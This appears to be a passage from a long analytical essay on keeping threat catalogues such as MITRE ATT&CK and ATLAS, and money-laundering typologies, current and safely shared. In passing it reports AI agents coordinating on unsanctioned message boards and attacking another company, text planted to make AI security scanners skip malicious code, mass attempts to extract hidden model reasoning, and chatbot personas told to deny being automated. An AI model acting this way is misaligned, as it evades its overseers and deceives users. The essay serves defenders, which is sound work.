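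A method may look new only because nobody recorded the earlier cases, and this is a better reason to doubt how new the July message board was. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation and summarised it under the same title, notes that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If someone had written up those cases as a catalogue entry, the July message board would have been a repeat or a variant, and editors could have concentrated on what had changed: the scale of the cooperation and the attack on another company.

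An editor should also be careful not to overstate how general the pattern is. OpenAI says the main model involved was an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but Greenblatt estimates its share at roughly 5% of the activity. METR's investigation mostly covered one week in July, and METR had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. This evidence would justify a provisional entry. Similar behaviour from another developer's models would be a good reason to make the entry permanent.

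### Splitting too much and lumping too much

An editor who creates entries too quickly will end up with many that contain only one or two cases. Coders will find it harder to agree on which of two similar entries applies, and defenders will have to keep rearranging their work. For example, when ATT&CK divided its "Defense Evasion" goal in April 2026, Elastic's customers needed to update detection rules, even though, as D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out, attackers did not change their behaviour that day. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* tells customers how to find the affected rules.

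Some technique numbers changed too. MITRE merged "Impair Defenses" (T1562) into a new technique, T1685. In Anthropic's study, 54.9% of accounts had used T1562. If Anthropic repeats the study with a later version of ATT&CK, it will have to translate the old labels before it can tell whether that share has risen.

Splitting can also make the threat appear to grow faster than it does. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 66 techniques in ATLAS in October 2025 and 84 in November, an increase of 27%. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks grew by only about 2% between MITRE's April and October 2026 releases, from 222 techniques to 227. Attackers are unlikely to have invented 18 methods in a month, so much of the increase in ATLAS probably came from MITRE cataloguing methods that already existed, although attacks on AI agents may well be developing faster than attacks on ordinary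 networks.

Lumping methods together causes less visible problems. Strom and colleagues describe an intruder who wants to learn how a computer connects to its network. The intruder can run ipconfig, a standard Windows program, or get the same details through PowerShell, another Windows tool. ATT&CK puts both under one technique, so a team that watches only for ipconfig could mark the technique as covered and still miss an intruder who uses PowerShell. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense found the same problem in a case study of a real group, Volt Typhoon, where high coverage of techniques could hide gaps in what defenders would detect.

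A category can also become too broad to separate dangerous cases from ordinary ones. Defense Evasion appeared in 84.4% of the accounts in Anthropic's study. The highest-risk and lowest-risk actors used it about equally often, so an investigator could infer almost nothing about an account's risk from its being in that category.

Wrongly lumping two methods together is usually harder to correct than wrongly separating them. An editor can merge two entries by pointing both old numbers to a new one, but splitting an entry requires rereading every case in it, and the person who first coded the cases may not have recorded the detail that now matters. It therefore makes sense to file a doubtful case as a variant, record exactly what was different about it, and promote it to a subtype if an indicator or countermeasure turns out to fail. The exception is a case like Hugging Face, where safeguards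 have already failed and the next case could do serious damage. Such a case warrants a provisional entry immediately, because an unnecessary entry does much less harm than waiting for a second break-in.

### Using software to find the closest entry

The procedure depends on finding the closest existing entry, which gets harder as a catalogue grows. Editors at the AI Incident Database have done this by hand. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could help the editors link a new report to an incident already in the database.

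Russo and colleagues used 3,805 reports about 815 incidents. A language model converts the text of each report and each incident into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares a new report with every incident and ranks the incidents from most to least similar. Russo and colleagues trained the models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on 475 reports they had set aside.

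The best model put the correct incident among its top three suggestions for 98.2% of the reports, compared with 58.4% for a traditional word-matching search method. When the best model was given only the title, without the description, its score fell to 77.2%. Choosing from three suggestions instead of 815 incidents would save an editor a lot of time.

Russo and colleagues also report that the software consistently improves with more training data, but their figures include a drop. When they trained the model on the oldest reports and then added newer ones in four batches, the top-three score rose from 92.1% to 94.0%, fell to 88.3%, and then rose to 95.3%, where it stayed. More data helped overall, but an editor could not count on every update to improve the software.

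The test also doesn't measure how well the software recognises a new incident, because every report in it had a correct match in the database. The software ranks the incidents it has, so it will offer a nearest match even for a new one. To measure this, researchers could remove some incidents entirely, submit the reports about them, and see whether a low similarity score reliably identifies them as new. They would also need to know how often a low score wrongly flags a report on an existing incident, since an editor who gets too many false alarms will start to ignore them.

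Even a perfect score on that test would show an ability to match events rather than methods. Reports on the same event tend to share names, places and odd details, such as the can of bear repellent in an example from Russo and colleagues, which a robot punctured in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, sending 24 workers to hospital. But reports on two cases of the same method may share very little. An article about the coding agent that deleted a company's live database would mention customers and lost records, while one about the agent that erased a user's drive might mention family photos. Both agents destroyed data outside the area where they were supposed to be working, and a similar restriction on their access might have stopped both.

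It is just as easy to mistake different failures for the same one. Two articles headlined "AI assistant leaks private emails" could use nearly the same words, even though one assistant obeyed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a message and the other had permission to open the wrong folder. Filtering out hidden instructions would not prevent the second leak.

The AI Incident Database defines a variant as an event with similar causes, harms and system characteristics to an earlier incident, so its editors need more than similar descriptions to identify one. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may overlook causes that a report does not spell out, and suggest using larger language models to look for them. Those models would still need information about the cause, which press coverage often leaves out.

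## How adversaries adapt and how a catalogue keeps up

An entry can be accurate when an editor writes it and out of date a few months later. People who discover that a bank or an AI company can detect their method have four main ways to respond, and these differ in how much of the old entry remains useful. A gang running a funnel account could use any of them:

| Response | What the gang might do | What the first bank could still notice |
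|---|---|---|
| Change surface details | Use a different company name and vary the size of the deposits | Cash arriving far from where the company trades |
| Substitute one step | Load prepaid cards instead of depositing cash | Money leaving quickly for a company that sells goods |
| Move to another provider or channel | Run the same scheme through a different bank | Almost nothing, because the activity is now elsewhere |
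| Recombine known steps | Send the money through an online casino and a cryptocurrency exchange before buying goods | Single steps that look fairly ordinary |

### How offenders get round detectors

The easiest way for adversaries to adapt is usually to change surface details, and AI is making this easier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes malware that obtains new or disguised code from Google's Gemini model while running, so a scanner that compares files with known samples may find no match. Groups linked to Russia have used two other programs against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain a lot of harmless code that a language model wrote as camouflage, including, in one program, 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight saving setting.

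Anthropic found similar attempts to avoid detection in a commercial fraud. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps in which AI personas posed as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio gave the internal parts of each app different names so that the app stores' similarity checks would not link the apps. It also hid some features during app store reviews.

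The same studio substituted hired people for its personas at the weakest point in its method, the video call. A user who suspects that a match is a bot may ask for one, and the personas could not make them. The studio mixed the hired people's profiles in with the others, at about one real person for every three personas.

Offenders can also search for a substitute systematically. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning from users, partly because rival AI developers collect it to train their own models. One developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful tricks in a larger campaign. Launderers can buy a substitute. According to Asia Times, an analysis of posts by Chinese-language laundering vendors found six main services, including money mules (people who move money through their own accounts),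 gambling platforms and cryptocurrency swaps. A gang that loses its mules could hire one of the other services.

People who misuse AI can often move easily to another account or model. Google found groups that pooled accounts with Gemini, Claude and OpenAI behind a single relay, so losing one account barely disrupted them. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), a study for the security research group Cisco Talos, describes someone who gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored version, which did the task. A company that sees only its own platform could mistake such a move for a success, because the misuse there has stopped.

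Adversaries can hide a scheme by recombining familiar steps. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies to the hired staff, and an image model for the profile pictures, so each provider saw only its own part. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises a case from Google's September 2026 report in which a criminal group hid malicious code in software packages and added text meant to make AI security scanners fail or skip the code. Poisoned packages and hidden instructions were both familiar, but the instructions could cause a defender who relied on an AI scanner to miss the malicious code.

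These cases show that all four responses happen, but not how often. They come from operations that companies caught, and Biasini's evidence consists of prompt logs that offenders left on their own machines. Careful offenders are therefore probably under-represented. Many people may not have needed to adapt, since Biasini found that most could get a model to comply without sophisticated techniques, often just by claiming to have permission.

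### Evasion or a better model?

A method can also change because the tools improved, whether or not anyone was trying to detect it. The Russian espionage group was clearly evading detection when its agents rebuilt its malware each time a security product flagged it. In another case that Mitchell relays, attackers went from breaking into a cloud system to collecting login details on a large scale in under six hours. Most of that speed came from a coding chatbot, which planned, built and ran the operation with little manual input. The operation also kept changing its network address, probably to evade detection, so one case can contain both kinds of change.

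An indicator can become less reliable because models improve, even if offenders don't try to evade it. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-resourced group, often one backed by a state. Anthropic no longer considers this reliable, because individuals now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Biasini has seen novices produce limited tools and advanced users build complex ones with the same kinds of model, and so puts more weight on the offender's own skill. The two findings are compatible, because a crude tool may still suggest a beginner even though a complex one is now weaker evidence of a state.

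An editor can look at three things to tell evasion from improvement. The simplest is timing. A change that follows a ban or a published warning is more likely to be evasion, while one that follows a model release is more likely to come from the model. The second is whether the change would help an unwatched attacker. Faster scanning would help one, but 32 checks of the daylight saving setting would not. The third is whether honest users have changed in the same way. If ordinary programmers also began leaving agents to work overnight, overnight activity has become a worse indicator of misuse.

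An editor has more to check when models improve than when offenders evade detection. Evasion mainly affects the entry whose indicators the offender is avoiding. A better model can affect any entry that assumes a limit on what an intruder can do, such as needing hours between steps, so the editor has to check every such entry, including those that still seem to work.

### Closing one route and opening another

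Displacement is the criminological term for offenders moving to another place or form of crime when a control stops them in one. To study the routes displacement could take in money laundering, Akartuna, Johnson and Thornton drew 793 laundering activities as a directed network in *A holistic network analysis of the money laundering threat landscape*. The activities came from their earlier review, *Motivating a standardised approach to financial intelligence*. Each activity is a point with arrows to the activities that can come next, and a complete laundering scheme is a path through the network.

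They measured which activities in the network were most central, as candidates for prevention. They also simulated interventions against one activity after another to see the effect on the rest of the network, and looked for groups of activities that belong together, to define typologies more systematically. The simulations showed that laundering is highly resilient. Blocking particular activities often failed to stop a scheme, because launderers could take a different path.

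Akartuna and colleagues argue that displacement can be useful. If the authorities cannot close every route, they can try to close the ones that are hard to watch, so that criminals move to schemes that are easier to detect. The funnel account is a plausible example, because the rules on large deposits push its couriers into making many small ones, which is one of the main signs that banks look for.

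Whether displacement helps depends on where criminals go. Suppose banks detect 10% of the schemes on a certain route and then close it. If half the criminals move to a route where banks detect 30% of schemes and half to one where they detect 5%, the overall detection rate rises to 17.5%. If only one in five moves to the first of these routes and the rest move to the second, the rate stays at 10%.

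The study does not show which schemes launderers would actually switch to. Its network consists of possible combinations, and a real gang may lack the contacts or money for many of them, so the simulations may overstate how easily gangs can switch. But the network probably also leaves out some routes, because it contains only activities that somebody has written up. The researchers did not measure the advantage of pushing criminals towards visible schemes, which is an argument about policy.

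The argument is weaker for AI misuse, because someone who loses access to a company's model can run an open-weight one privately, where no provider can monitor its use. The ban still helps if the replacement is less capable, but an AI company can't assume that the people it bans will become easier to find.

### How fast does an indicator age?

If offenders adapt, an indicator loses value while banks are still building detectors for it. A simple model assumes that the value halves at regular intervals:

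share of value remaining = 0.5^(time elapsed / half-life)

Suppose, for illustration, that an indicator's value halves every six months and that a bank takes nine months to put it into use. Nine months is one and a half half-lives, so about 35% of the original value (0.5^1.5) remains when the bank starts using the indicator. By then, the bank has also missed about 65% of the total benefit the indicator could have provided. If the bank took four and a half months instead, about 59% of the original value would remain.

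Computer security has more elaborate versions of this idea for "indicators of compromise", which are specific traces of an attack, such as the network address of an attacker's server. Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018), in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*, proposed a score that falls over time for indicators on MISP, an open-source platform where organisations share information about threats. *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (2019) gives a formula:

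score = base score × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

Here t is the time elapsed, τ is the time at which the indicator becomes worthless, and δ sets how quickly the score falls at first. Unlike the half-life model, this one reaches zero, so it suits cases with a known end date, such as an infected computer that the internet provider will disconnect if the owner doesn't clean it within a fixed period.

The remaining score depends heavily on δ. If an indicator lasts 18 months and takes nine to deploy, by then it keeps 75% of its original score when δ is 0.5, 50% when δ is 1, and 29% when δ is 2. One example in the MISP paper uses an end time of seven days. Another uses about two months for a web server that delivers malicious code, since the attackers may notice the detection and switch servers. Analysts chose these figures, and they are not measured rates of decay.

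Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023), in *Learning When to Say Goodbye*, studied when a defender should stop watching for an old indicator. They tested ageing models for network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints on more than a year of traffic from a real environment, and found that the answer depends on how much a missed attack costs compared with monitoring. They believed theirs was the first real-world evaluation of thresholds for dropping indicators.

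The half-life model can show when a defender should drop an indicator. Suppose a missed attack costs 100 times as much as a month of monitoring for one indicator, and a fresh indicator has an 8% chance each month of catching an attack that nothing else would. At first, monitoring is worth eight times its cost. With a six-month half-life, the benefit falls to the level of the cost after three halvings, or 18 months. If a missed attack cost twice as much, the indicator would be worth keeping for only six months longer.

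Nobody seems to have published a comparable decay rate for laundering red flags or for indicators of AI misuse, so the six-month half-life is only an assumption. An agency that revises its indicators, as Canada's did in 2021, could report how often each old indicator appears in new cases and among ordinary customers. Figures from two such revisions would be enough for a first estimate of the decay rate.

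### Why behaviour outlasts addresses

An indicator is likely to last longer if it describes something that is hard for the offender to change. Iklody and colleagues note that attackers move to new servers or change their approach once owners clean up the compromised machines. Google describes Android malware that makes switching even easier. Its operators can give it a new server and new Gemini access keys without reinstalling it on the victim's phone, so blocking the old server may stop them only briefly.

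Anthropic's report on the dating apps contains both kinds of indicator. It lists web domains, app names and a network address that Anthropic observed in April 2026, all of which the studio could have replaced by September. It also describes personas instructed never to admit they were automated, in apps that charged users to keep talking. The studio could not easily give up this practice, because it was how the business made money.

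Clues based on specific phrases are just as easy to evade. Google concluded that criminals had used AI to develop one attack program, partly because the code had textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Another attacker could remove these clues by deleting the comments. The program's purpose, getting past the second step of a login, would be harder to remove.

Behavioural indicators, however, match more innocent people than server addresses do. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the fraud was not visible in any single conversation. By contrast, hardly anyone has an honest reason to contact a server that exists only to control malware. A catalogue therefore needs both kinds of indicator. An address should have an expiry date, after which defenders stop using it unless someone has seen it again, while a behaviour needs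 only a review date.

The claim that behaviour lasts longer rests mostly on how hard it is for offenders to change it, since there are no measured lifespans to compare. It fits the finding that the most common techniques among 832 accounts banned by Anthropic changed little over a year. But the claim may become less true, because an AI agent that can rebuild a malicious program could also vary the order and timing of an attack, which used to take a skilled person's time.

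### What should prompt a review

Some events make an entry doubtful immediately, so editors should not rely on scheduled reviews alone. The clearest example is a confirmed case that the entry's indicators should have caught but did not. Another is a new law or control, since people will look for ways around it, as launderers did when Mexico restricted deposits of US cash. AI catalogues also need a review when developers release a much more capable model or give models access to a new kind of tool. When criminals first use a technique that only researchers had demonstrated, an editor should check the entry's countermeasures.

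Editors then have to decide how quickly to publish the result. MITRE has traditionally released ATT&CK every April and October. A technique discovered at a random time waits three months on average for the next release, even if the editors write the entry immediately. An indicator with the illustrative six-month half-life loses nearly 30% of its value during that wait. Monthly releases would reduce the loss to about 6%.

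### ATLAS from September 2025

MITRE recently switched from irregular to monthly updates of ATLAS. MITRE lists 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, with gaps of up to seven months. The September 2025 update added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all of them about AI agents or the data sources that models search. The agent techniques, which MITRE developed with the security company Zenity, include corrupting an agent's memory and using the agent's own tools to smuggle data out.

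The next two months brought even more. The November figures come from Vectra AI, which cites MITRE's record of changes:

| ATLAS contents | September 2025 (version 5.0.0) | November 2025 (version 5.1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 84 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 56 |
| Countermeasures | 26 | 32 |
| Case studies | 33 | 42 |

ATLAS had reached version 5.4.0 by February 2026, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a third-party reference page. That is consistent with roughly monthly releases, a schedule Cunningham and Dotter confirmed in May. They credit a project involving 16 companies, five of them banks, with helping to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. The project also made it easier for outsiders to propose entries.

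Even monthly releases are slow when an attack is already spreading, so MITRE has added a faster way to publish urgent findings. Cunningham and Dotter describe the first "Rapid Response Report", a quick analysis of a new incident with advice for defenders. This appears to be MITRE's investigation of the OpenClaw agent, which the third-party page dates to 9 February 2026. That month's scheduled release included entries for publishing a poisoned agent tool and for escaping from an agent to its host computer. Both closely match steps in the OpenClaw attacks, so the urgent report and the scheduled release seem to have been coordinated.

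An example from May suggests the updates were useful. The Android program in Google's report sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini and taps or swipes according to the model's response. Google could file this under an existing ATLAS technique, "Deploy AI Agent". Without that entry, Google would have had to describe the behaviour in its own words, and other defenders would have found it harder to match to their own cases.

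Publishing quickly also has drawbacks. An editor who has only a few days to analyse an incident will sometimes describe one product's problem as a general method, or call a technique new when someone has already demonstrated it elsewhere. MITRE could mark techniques from a rapid report as provisional, then confirm, merge or withdraw them in a later release. It would also be sensible to publish new entries every month but change the categories only once or twice a year, so that defenders do not have to keep reorganising their detectors.

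### Version numbers and mappings

Frequent releases make it more important to record which version someone used. According to MITRE's *Version History*, a normal ATT&CK release raises the first part of the version number, while the second part is for small corrections that don't usually add content. ATLAS evidently uses a different rule, because it gained 18 techniques and a tactic between versions 5.0.0 and 5.1.0. A security team that tracked only the first part of the number would miss those additions.

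Google's May report came out 13 days after MITRE split ATT&CK's "Defense Evasion" category, but it still listed techniques under the old heading and gave no version number in its tables. Readers who know about the split can work out that Google used an older version, but others might look for "Defense Evasion" in the current catalogue and not find it.

A mapping solves this problem by connecting each old entry or category to its current equivalent. With each ATT&CK release, MITRE publishes a list of changes in one format for people and another for software. The *Data Components* page from its Center for Threat-Informed Defense shows the old and new wording of changed entries side by side. Software can handle a renamed entry by itself, but when an entry is split, a person still has to reread the cases.

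Adding a field also means recoding old entries, even if no category has changed. When MITRE added maturity ratings to the techniques in ATLAS, it had to rate the older techniques too, or a search for attacks seen in real incidents would have missed them. An editor should also record the date and reason for each change of code, so that researchers can check whether a trend reflects a change in criminal behaviour or the recoding.

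### Retiring entries without losing them

Catalogues tend to grow because adding an entry is easier than removing one. A long list takes defenders more time to use, and old indicators can flag honest people long after criminals have stopped using the methods they describe. But if an editor deletes an entry, reports that cite it no longer make sense, and the catalogue will lack that entry if criminals use the method again.

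An entry can leave ATT&CK's active catalogue in three ways. MITRE "revokes" an entry when a different one replaces it, and "deprecates" an entry when it is no longer in use and has no replacement. A "deleted" entry is no longer in the data. Revoking is best for a merged technique, because anyone who looks up the old number can follow it to the new one. Deprecating is best for a method that attackers seem to have stopped using, and MITRE can reverse the decision, as it did in October 2026 for a way of delivering malicious mobile apps.

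The same approach would work for money laundering indicators. FINTRAC could move an indicator to an inactive list and record the date of the last confirmed case, the reason for retiring it and the name of any replacement. Banks would no longer have to check it routinely, but an investigator working on an old case could still find it.

Before retiring an indicator, an editor needs to know why it has stopped appearing. Criminals may have found an easier method, or they may be avoiding the old one only because banks watch for it. In the second case, the indicator may still be useful even if it rarely produces an alert. For example, few couriers for a funnel account deposit more than $10,000 at once, but the rules on large deposits still matter. Without them, couriers could make fewer, larger deposits, and banks would no longer see the pattern of many small ones.

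### Measuring how current a catalogue is

The number of entries is a poor measure of whether a catalogue is up to date, partly because people count them differently. EC-Council, a training company, says ATLAS has 170 techniques, about twice Vectra AI's figure for November 2025. The larger number probably includes sub-techniques. Counting those would have brought the November total to 140.

A better measure is the time from the first known sighting of a method to the publication of an entry. Editors should report the median and the slowest tenth, since a few very late entries may account for most of the harm. They should revise the figures when they find earlier cases. For example, the delay for an entry on the AI agents' unsanctioned message boards would be two months longer if measured from the ones in training in May rather than from the July attack on Hugging Face.

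Defenders can also receive information before it is made public. Anthropic published the dating apps' network address about five months after observing it. Under the illustrative half-life, the address would have retained 56% of its value by then. But Anthropic had already given details directly to Apple, Google and the other AI companies, so they could act before the report came out. A catalogue with a similar arrangement should record both the date it shared the details privately and the date it published them.

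A rise in the share of cases filed under "other" suggests that the categories are getting out of date. If the share goes from 4% to 12% in a year, an editor should read those cases together and look for a common method. A low share is only weak evidence that the categories are current, because broad categories can fit almost anything, as ATT&CK's did with the activity in Anthropic's 832 accounts. Coders could therefore also mark cases that fit a category but whose most important feature has no label.

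Two further measures would show whether older entries are being neglected: the share that an editor has reviewed in the past year, and the age of the latest confirmed case behind each one. An entry whose latest case is five years old may still be valid, but someone should have checked whether it is.

Any of these figures can improve without the catalogue getting better. Editors under pressure to publish quickly could open thin entries after a single case, and editors who want a small "other" category could force cases into entries they don't fit. A maintainer can guard against this by also publishing how many new entries were later merged or withdrawn, and by having a second person recode a random sample of cases. If the time to publication falls from six months to one but half the new entries are merged or withdrawn within a year, the shorter time greatly overstates what defenders have gained.

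## Sharing entries with defenders without helping attackers

Editors who want defenders to act on an entry have to decide how much of it to publish. An entry on funnel accounts could describe the method in general, list the warning signs, or give the exact rule a bank uses, such as an alert after three cash deposits in a week at branches far from the business. Almost any bank could use the general description. The exact rule would help banks more, but couriers who read it would know to stop at two deposits.

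### The argument over publication

Cochrane (2023), in *Typologies*, asked five anti-money-laundering experts whether authorities should publish every typology. Tristram Hicks, a former detective superintendent at New Scotland Yard, saw little risk. He thinks launderers learn from more experienced launderers rather than from official reports, and that academic papers and television dramas already explain the main methods. Chris Mathers, who worked undercover for the Canadian police, said that agents posing as launderers did the same things as the criminals and that none of it was new.

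But a launderer who knows a method may not know what a bank checks. Couriers for a funnel account keep each deposit under $10,000 because that limit is public, and they could stay under a bank's private limits too if they knew them. Hicks himself recalled that British police found a copy of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 in a drug dealer's bedside drawer, so some criminals do study the rules. His argument also applies better to experienced launderers than to beginners, who could learn from a detailed report.

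Ross Delston, an American lawyer and former banking regulator, argued for withholding some material. He said some methods are so simple that criminals who read the details could change their behaviour just enough to avoid raising red flags. He wants every financial intelligence unit to have researchers who write longer typologies for restricted circulation, in some cases only among the units.

Withholding typologies from banks is a problem because banks do most of the detecting, and they cannot build rules from typologies they never receive. Delston also complained that public typologies are too general and too heavily redacted to help much, which would get worse if authorities moved more detail into restricted versions. John Cassara, a former US Treasury special agent, thinks secrecy matters far less than enforcement. His example is the Black Market Peso Exchange, a way of turning drug dollars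 into pesos through trade. The authorities have known about it since the early 1970s and have published reports on it, but he thinks they are powerless to stop it. Publishing those reports has not solved the problem, though secrecy would not have helped much either.

Delston was also concerned that an overly specific typology could reveal which bank employee noticed a scheme and put that person in danger. This is a good reason to remove names and job titles, but it doesn't require hiding the method.

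Ursula M'Crystal, a former South African police officer who has worked in financial intelligence units in Africa, said that whether to restrict a list depends on the country, including how corrupt it is. If officials sell information, a restricted list might reach criminals before it reaches most banks. She also described a case that favours openness, in which American authorities broke up a ring that stole catalytic converters, car parts that contain platinum and other precious metals. In many countries scrapyards have no anti-money-laundering duties, so they would never receive a confidential warning.

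None of the five gave figures on how often criminals change their methods after a typology comes out. An example with invented numbers shows why those figures matter. Suppose a new rule catches 30% of the schemes at any bank that uses it, and the authorities send it privately to banks that see 10% of all schemes. The rule then catches 3% of the total. Now suppose the authorities publish the rule, every bank adopts it, and criminals adapt until it catches only 10% of schemes. That is still more than three times as many as under private sharing. But if the banks that receive the rule privately see 60% of all schemes, they catch 18% of the total, and private sharing is better for as long as the rule stays secret.

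Restricted sharing works best when a few organisations see most of the activity. That may be true of attacks that need the most capable AI models, because only a few companies run those models. It is less likely to be true of ordinary scams, because criminals can use almost any model for them.

### Three tiers

An editor can also release different parts of the same entry to different people. The table shows how this might work for the two examples used so far:

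| Tier | Who receives it | Funnel account | AI-assisted romance scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pattern | Anyone | How the scheme works, and general signs such as cash deposits far from the business | The ping, zing and sting, and general signs such as requests to keep a conversation secret |
| Restricted indicators | Vetted banks or AI developers | The number and timing of deposits in recent cases | Current scripts, web domains and the combinations of requests that best identify scammers |
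| Case data | Named investigators, or a company that needs to act | Account numbers and the names of depositors | Account details, transcripts and payment records |

The public tier should still contain some indicators. Signs that follow from how a scheme makes money are hard for criminals to change even after they read about them, so publishing them does little harm. Thresholds are easy to avoid once known, so they belong in the restricted tier. A scammer's web domain should be restricted only briefly, because once the scammer abandons it, keeping it secret has no benefit and researchers can use it to link old cases.

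### Canada's Targeted Indicator Profiles

Canada adopted a version of this approach in 2026 in response to a rise in extortion. The finance minister instructed FINTRAC to produce and share tailored indicators (Government of Canada, *Letter from the Minister of Finance and National Revenue*, 2026). FINTRAC's *Working in partnership with the private sector to counter extortion* describes a three-stage plan. FINTRAC first sends early indicators to financial institutions and businesses through trusted channels, in Targeted Indicator Profiles (TIP sheets). It then holds events for the sectors most likely to see extortion payments, and finally publishes a bulletin for every business that has to report.

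According to GRIP's *Ottawa mobilizes FINTRAC to counter extortion*, the profiles go to "key financial entities", and FINTRAC plans to use private-sector feedback to update them faster as methods change. An indicator can therefore get some practical testing before it reaches the public list. If several banks found that it mostly flagged honest customers, FINTRAC could correct or drop it.

The public bulletin, published on 23 April 2026, covers extortion aimed at Canada's South Asian diaspora. The most sensitive material goes only to police and other authorised bodies. FINTRAC can give them details from its files when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the information is relevant to an investigation or prosecution. Police can then use those details to obtain orders for the banks' records.

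By the day of the bulletin, FINTRAC had made more than 100 such disclosures about extortion in 2026, covering more than 300 subjects and over 63,000 transactions (FINTRAC, 2026). That was well above the total for the previous two years. The increase is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the profiles worked, because FINTRAC had also assigned more staff to extortion and sent officers to work with local police. A better test of the profiles would compare reports from banks that received one early with reports from similar banks that had to wait for the bulletin.

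### What AI companies publish and what they share privately

Company threat reports provide most of the public tier for AI misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025, one to four months apart. Such reports describe cases and methods but generally leave out how the company's detectors work, such as how many suspicious requests prompt an investigator to look at an account.

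Companies also share information privately. OpenAI passed indicators from the later Cambodian scam to other companies and the authorities, and Anthropic gave details of the fraudulent dating apps to Apple and Google before publishing them. These arrangements can be quick, but a developer the company doesn't contact learns nothing until the report comes out. Under FINTRAC's plan, every reporting business at least knows that a public version will follow.

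MITRE runs a more formal exchange called AI Incident Sharing. Anyone can report an attack or accident through its website (MITRE, 2024). MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised data about real incidents. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes the data as sanitised and technically focused. Useful details, according to the paper, include the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected.

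MITRE promised anonymity at the launch but did not explain how it removes identifying details. Deleting a company's name may not be enough. If only one airline has a chatbot that can rebook flights and issue vouchers, a description of the chatbot's tools identifies the airline. MITRE could say only that the chatbot "can change a customer's booking", but a defender might need to know the exact combination of tools to check whether its own system has the same weakness.

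### The Frontier Model Forum

The largest AI developers have their own channel. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out:

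- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards)
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

A recipient may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, it could test its own model against a rival's list of jailbreaks, but could not use the list in a sales pitch.

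By February 2026, Frontier Model Forum members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the agreement to develop test data for prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum says that sharing has produced concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no figures in either account, so outsiders cannot verify this.

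The agreement is deliberately narrow, which the Forum argues keeps the information useful to the teams that receive it. It probably doesn't cover many of the cases in public catalogues. For example, a romance scammer who asks a chatbot to translate endearments has not broken into the model, bypassed a safeguard or used a capability that threatens society. Members may well warn each other about scams outside the agreement.

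### Government channels

The US government was planning a broader body for AI but had not set it up by early 2026. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). An ISAC lets companies, usually in the same industry, exchange warnings about threats. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber office. In February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

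IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, had already proposed using existing centres instead, in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. These centres have members and procedures in place, so they could start sooner. But the banks' centre and the hospitals' centre might each see one case of the same AI attack, and somebody would still have to connect the two cases.

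In July 2026, the government opened a different channel called Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse run by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. It collects software vulnerabilities that AI has helped to find, checks them, removes duplicates and helps to get them fixed. It is not set up to handle cases of people misusing AI models, which makes it different from an AI-ISAC. For attacks on AI systems themselves, a CISA playbook (2025) explains how companies can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities and what the agency will do with the reports.

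### What a recipient needs

A warning is much less useful if the recipient can't match it to earlier warnings, load it into software or tell whether it is still valid. Each tier needs the same five pieces of information, in different forms:

| | Public pattern | Restricted indicators | Case data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | A permanent number for the pattern | The pattern's number plus one for each indicator | A random case number that reveals no names |
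| Machine-readable format | Text for people, with a version for software | A format that detection software can load | Standard fields sent through a secure channel |
| Evidence level | Theoretical, demonstrated or used in real cases | Number of cases, and any known false alarms | Confirmed or only suspected |
| Expiry date | A date for review | A date to stop using it, and one to end the secrecy | A date to delete personal details |
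| Way to report back | A public form for corrections and new cases | Counts of alerts and confirmed cases | A named contact |

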